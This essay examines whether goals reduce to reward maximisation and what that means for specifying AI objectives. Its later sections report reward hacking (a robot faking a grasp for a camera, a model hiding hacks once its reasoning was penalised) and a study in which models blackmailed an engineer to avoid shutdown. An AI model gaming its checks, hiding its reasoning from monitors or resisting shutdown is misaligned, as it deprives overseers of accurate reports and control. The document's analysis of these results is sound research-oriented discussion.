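The toss now beats a gift worth 10, and the parent's preference no longer breaks independence. Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal allows this change because the preferences are over whole histories, not only over who ends up with the treat. They treat an agent that dislikes risk in a similar way. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it chooses whichever number it did not get, so the total is always 1. A reward based only on the latest step can express this goal only if the state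 includes what happened earlier.

If we can add anything to the description of an outcome, we can make any preference fit the reward hypothesis, and the hypothesis then has very little content. Here the addition is reasonable because the parent does care about fairness. But the example shows how much the hypothesis depends on describing outcomes correctly.

### Goals that people cannot compare

A reward function requires completeness, meaning that the agent must rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Adding detail to the outcome is less useful against an objection to this requirement. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some philosophers consider values such as happiness and justice incomparable. It is also unclear what common unit could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Abel and colleagues recommend keeping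 reward but staying open to other ways of describing goals.

Sutton considered this objection in the AIhub interview. He granted that a good home life and a good work life can seem incomparable, but said people trade one off against the other all the time. He regards the single number as a null hypothesis that he will keep for as long as he can.

People do make these choices, but that does not prove they had ranked the options. Suppose someone is torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra $100 a year for lawyers should decide it for her. If she is still torn after the raise, she was probably not indifferent, and she had no preference either. She will eventually choose a career, and an observer could then assign numbers that fit her choice, but this would not show that she had compared the careers on one scale beforehand. This is a more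 serious problem for the reward hypothesis than the coin toss, because the missing comparison is part of her goal and not a detail left out of the outcome.

Amir and colleagues go further and derive both states and preferences from the goal. Someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat every route there as the same. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. Amir and colleagues call such a group of equivalent experiences a *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. More precisely, a telic state is a set of probability distributions over experiences that the goal ranks as equally good. The same ranking determines which states exist and which are better, so the agent does not need a separate reward function.

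This account defines a goal in almost the same way as Bowling and colleagues' theorem, as a ranking of possible experiences. When the ranking meets the five conditions, a reward function can represent it. Amir and colleagues count maximising reward as one goal among many and say that their theory "extends and complements, rather than contradicts" reinforcement learning. They doubt that a reward function is always a good explanation, even where one exists. A musician may enjoy the patterns in a piece as she plays it, and a number assigned to the performance would not explain what she enjoys. This objection does not affect the mathematics, but it is relevant to Sutton's hypothesis that goals can be *well* thought of as reward maximisation.

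### Why people stick to their goals

If goals were only a means to reward, people should abandon a goal when another offers the same reward for less effort. Molinaro and Collins describe studies by Cheng and colleagues (2023) in which participants moved through a grid to either of two equally distant targets, as fast as possible. Once they had planned a route, a supposedly random disturbance moved them closer to the other target. Most kept going to the target they had chosen.

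In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) review evidence that people stick with goals for reasons beyond reluctance to waste past effort. In one study, adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to keep their goal, although they had not yet invested anything in it. In another study, participants working towards a goal increasingly ignored improvements in the alternatives but still reacted when their own goal became less valuable. A person who simply compared the values of two goals would respond equally to a 2-point loss in their own goal and a 2-point gain in the alternative.

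This is good evidence that adopting a goal changes how people make decisions, but it does not show that they have stopped pursuing reward. Suppose each target in the grid is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. If the chosen target is now 6 steps away and the other is 4, staying brings 4 and switching brings 6. But if a person gets a bonus of 3 for finishing what she started, staying brings 7, which is better than switching. A reward theorist can always add such a bonus, but has to explain why people would have it.

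According to Holton and colleagues, sticking to a goal saves people the effort of reconsidering it, protects it from passing temptations, and keeps them motivated when the eventual benefit is distant or abstract. Someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne can plan the shopping without thinking about other meals, and is less likely to buy a takeaway on the way home. Behaviour that loses points in one experiment may therefore benefit people over a lifetime.

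Their account also makes the circularity less troubling, because it separates choosing a goal from pursuing it. People may join a football game for exercise and company, but once it starts they want to win, and that goal provides the reward during the game. The goal can outlast these benefits, as when a player carries on after the game has stopped being healthy or enjoyable.

### Whether pursuing reward could produce goals

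The claim that maximising reward is enough for intelligence would be wrong if intelligence required setting goals and this ability could not develop from pursuing a reward. Sutton thinks it can develop that way. In the AIhub interview, he said that reward is enough to specify the problem a learner has to solve, but that the learner may need models of the world and goals of its own to solve it. He said AlphaZero started with only the reward for winning and developed subgoals such as keeping the king safe. On this view, the goal-setting that Molinaro and Collins describe is part of the solution.

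Sutton also told Patel how a distant reward could guide someone through ten years of building a company. The founder learns to predict the eventual outcome, and every sign of progress raises the prediction. That rise reinforces what she has just done, as in temporal-difference learning. Molinaro and Collins accept a similar process for subgoals, which can gain value because reaching them has led to success. The psychologist Kou Murayama has a related reward-learning account of human motivation, in which broad motives such as a need for competence arise from simpler computations of reward, including the reward of filling a gap in one's knowledge, rather than being basic causes of behaviour.

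These accounts work best when a subgoal leads to something the learner already wants. They don't explain as well why a child spends half an hour building a tower and knocks it down as soon as it is finished, or why Saint Simeon Stylites lived on a pillar in the desert for 36 years. Molinaro and Collins suggest that seemingly pointless goals help children learn to give value to neutral outcomes, a skill they will need as adults. If so, evolution did not have to provide a reward for building towers, because a general reward for learning or progress could lead children to invent many goals, including useless ones. This is a plausible explanation of the child's behavior, but it explains less of Simeon's.

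The experiments on goals cannot show whether pursuing reward would produce the ability to adopt goals, because every participant already had it. A direct test would be to give a learner without this ability a simple reward in a rich environment and see whether it begins to set its own goals.

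## What the argument means for specifying the objectives of AI agents

Molinaro and Collins say little about AI. They note that engineers usually set an artificial agent's reward function to solve a particular problem. Their definition of reward, which depends on the current goal, is meant for biological agents, though they think it may prompt innovation in AI. They remark that when machines set their own goals, it is harder to distinguish *extrinsic* reward, which comes from a function fixed in advance, from *intrinsic* reward, which the agent computes for itself. Such a machine changes its reward function whenever it picks a new goal.

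Molinaro and Collins's most practical remark is about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine observes behaviour, assumes it is optimal, and infers which reward function would explain it. They think this might help align machines with human values, but warn that errors in inferring goals can lead to unwanted learning. One study they review suggests how such errors could arise. Children fetched items from a room efficiently when simply asked to, but added unnecessary steps, such as following patterns on the floor, when asked to do it playfully. A machine that assumed the children wanted only the items would infer that they were bad at fetching, while one that treated every step as necessary might learn to follow the patterns too.

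Molinaro and Collins give no advice on how to specify an AI agent's objective, so applying their argument to that problem goes beyond what they wrote.

### Three ways to get a room tidied

Suppose someone wants a robot to tidy a room. The robot's objective could take three forms:

| Form of the objective | Who chooses the goal | Where the reward comes from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward function | The engineer, before training | A fixed rule, such as +1 for each toy put in the box | The rule rewards something other than a tidy room |
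| Goal given as an input | The user, for each job | A check of whether the robot has reached that goal | The request leaves something out, or an untidy room passes the check |
| Goals the agent generates | The robot | The robot's check of its own goal | The robot learns skills nobody wanted and never tidies |

A robot that gets +1 for each toy it puts in a box earns 10 by tidying up ten toys. It can then tip the box out and earn 10 more by putting them back. Researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute made a similar mistake in 1998. They rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for moving towards its destination but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles.

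An engineer would prevent both failures by rewarding the agent for getting closer to a set point, as in the models of hunger and thirst that Juechems and Summerfield extend to ambitions. If the distance is the number of toys on the floor, tipping out the box gives a reward of −10, and the whole cycle of tipping and tidying adds up to zero. But this doesn't help if the engineer forgets a set point. If the owner also wants the books on the shelf, a robot rewarded only for toys will leave the books where they are.

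A *goal-conditioned agent* receives its goal as an input, so the same robot can learn to put toys in the box or books on the shelf. Its reward function has the form r(state, goal), like the table for the two skiers. Engineers can also train it with hindsight experience replay. If the robot aims for the box and the toy lands on the shelf, they record the attempt as a success at the goal "toy on the shelf", so the robot can learn from it how to reach the shelf. This relabeling is only for training, because changing the goal to match the result would be cheating during a real job.

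An *autotelic agent* sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. In a 2022 survey of such agents, Cédric Colas and colleagues describe a goal as a representation of the goal together with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. An autotelic robot might sort the toys by colour or build towers from them, and so learn skills that would later help it tidy. But it would have no reason to tidy unless someone gave it that goal or made tidiness affect which goals it chose.

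Molinaro also worked on ACES (2024), a method in which a language model sets itself programming puzzles. According to Molinaro's *publications* page, ACES labels each puzzle by which of ten programming skills a solver might need, then searches for new puzzles that it can still solve. It found more varied puzzles than earlier methods. The language model invents the puzzles, but the researchers chose the ten skills and decided that variety was worth having. Similarly, in Molinaro and Collins's account, people who choose their own goals still need some reward that does not come from the current goal.

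### Why a stated goal can still be gamed

A machine that learns from success and failure still needs a reward function when it is given a goal, because it needs a way to tell the two apart. Colas and colleagues' definition of a goal makes this explicit by including a check for whether the goal has been met, and that check is a reward function. Stating a goal is therefore not necessarily safer than writing a reward function, even though "tidy the room" is closer to what the owner wants than "+1 per toy".

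If a camera checks a tidying robot's work by looking for toys on the floor, the robot can pass by pushing them under the rug. OpenAI described a real case in 2017, in which people judged from a camera image whether a robot had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

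Molinaro and Collins's experiments with goal pictures could not reveal this problem, because the goal picture appeared only after a participant pressed the correct key. Nobody could produce the sign of success without succeeding. The experiments' evidence that people learn from a stated goal therefore doesn't show that a stated goal is hard to game.

Giving a model a goal in words also does not guarantee that the model will pursue it, because the model can pursue reward instead. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model in an artificial test that offered both direct instructions and hints about what would earn reward. The model increasingly favoured the hints as it went through more reinforcement learning aimed at improving its abilities. This result comes from one small environment.

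Google provides a larger example, in which a penalty for reward hacking was misapplied to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They describe a small training run that was not part of any production model:

| Measure | Change during training |
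|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that it did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If hacks increased as much as the features associated with them, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. Google wanted less hacking, but the penalty applied to mentions of hacking, and those mentions decreased.

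Reward hacking is more common in some models than in others. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training can evidently reduce the problem, but a lower rate of detected cheating is reassuring only if the detector lacks the weakness that Google found.

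### Teaching the reasons for a goal

If every check is incomplete, a developer might instead try to teach a model why some ways of reaching a goal are unacceptable. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the model fictional dilemmas in which it had a strong goal and could achieve it unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model initially misbehaved in 22% of cases.

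The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then rewrote the instructions used to generate the examples so that the assistant explained its ethical reasons more often. The behaviour in the examples was still correct, but misbehaviour fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

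They got the same improvement from 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of conversations in which the *user* faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, compared with about 85 million tokens in the largest set of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave, misbehaviour was 19%.

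Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can also hide a problem without fixing it, because the test stops detecting misbehaviour that continues elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases.

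A related result suggests that a model's earlier training affects what it learns from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. These models may be like the two skiers, who learn different things from the same slope.

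But neither Google's result nor Anthropic's result tests Molinaro and Collins's theory. A test would have to change a learner's current goal, keep everything else the same, and measure the effect on its states, actions and rewards. Google's run involved a misplaced penalty. Kutasov and colleagues changed the training text, and in most of their experiments the model learned by imitating examples, without any reward. Their results do support the narrower practical point that a model can learn more from the reasons for a choice than from the choice alone.

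### Several rewards, or one that depends on the user

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to the single number itself. They reply to Silver and colleagues that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. Suppose the owner of the untidy room cares about both tidiness and not breaking things, and the robot has three plans:

| Plan | Tidiness | Care |
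|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 0 |
| Barely touch anything | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

Many owners would want the compromise, but a weighted average of the two scores never ranks it first. With equal weights, the extreme plans score 5 and the compromise scores 4. With unequal weights, one of the extreme plans scores even higher.

This is a good argument against weighted averages, but an owner could still use a single number by scoring each plan by its *lower* result. The scores are then 0, 0 and 4, and the compromise wins. It is harder to find a single number for an owner who always prefers the plan with less risk of breakage, and considers tidiness only when the risks are equal. This preference violates the continuity condition in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, because no gamble with any chance of a breakage is as good as leaving the room untidy.

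Separate rewards are useful in practice because they make priorities easier to change. If a baby falls asleep next door, the robot can give more weight to quiet without relearning what makes noise. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent works out the best behaviour for many possible priorities, selects one, acts, and then has an overseer review the result. The overseer can see which objective the agent sacrificed for which. The agent could also stop and ask when it meets an unfamiliar trade-off. In their example, a parrot is loose in an automated factory, and the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

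Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal ones, as evolution produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company, but they think it is more practical to design the separate rewards directly. They are also alarmed by Silver and colleagues' example of an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles, which reminds them of the thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity to make paperclips. Separate rewards would not remove this danger, because each one still needs a check that the agent could game. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superhuman agent might deceive its overseers.

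In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton keep reward as a single number but let the user's goal determine how the agent computes it. They suggest using a neural network to compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction then serves as feedback for adjusting the network, so a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning from measurements. They suggest that signs of human concern could lead to a correction of the reward before a paperclip maker used up the Earth's resources.

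This is close to the goal-dependent reward that Molinaro and Collins describe in people, but it shifts the difficulty to giving accurate feedback. If an owner glances into the room and is satisfied, the reward network will learn that toys under the rug are acceptable. The correction works only if people notice the problem in time and the agent does not learn to hide it.

### Value capture

Counting steps as a measure of fitness is also a typical example of *value capture*, the drift from a rich value to a simple metric. Molinaro and Collins, who study how people compress a goal into a short rule, suggest that this happens because a simple rule takes less mental effort and makes learning more efficient, even if the person no longer learns quite what they intended.

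Compressing a goal resembles reward hacking, since in both cases a learner gets better at satisfying a stand-in for what mattered, but the simplification happens at a different point. A person who starts counting steps to be healthy may remember that goal when an injured knee makes walking harmful. In AI, the engineer usually simplifies the goal before training starts, so the machine may never have had the richer one. Molinaro and Collins attribute compression to the limits of working memory, whereas engineers use simple checks mainly because what they want is hard to define or measure. Giving a machine more memory would therefore not supply the parts of the goal the engineers left out.

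The compression experiments did not produce value capture either. When every filled figure was a goal, the rule "choose filled figures" was perfectly accurate, so participants lost nothing by using it. Molinaro and Collins propose testing whether a rule that leaves something out leads people to misjudge outcomes they have not seen before. An experimenter could let participants learn that all the goal pictures are purple, then show them a purple picture that is not a goal and see whether they still treat it as a success.
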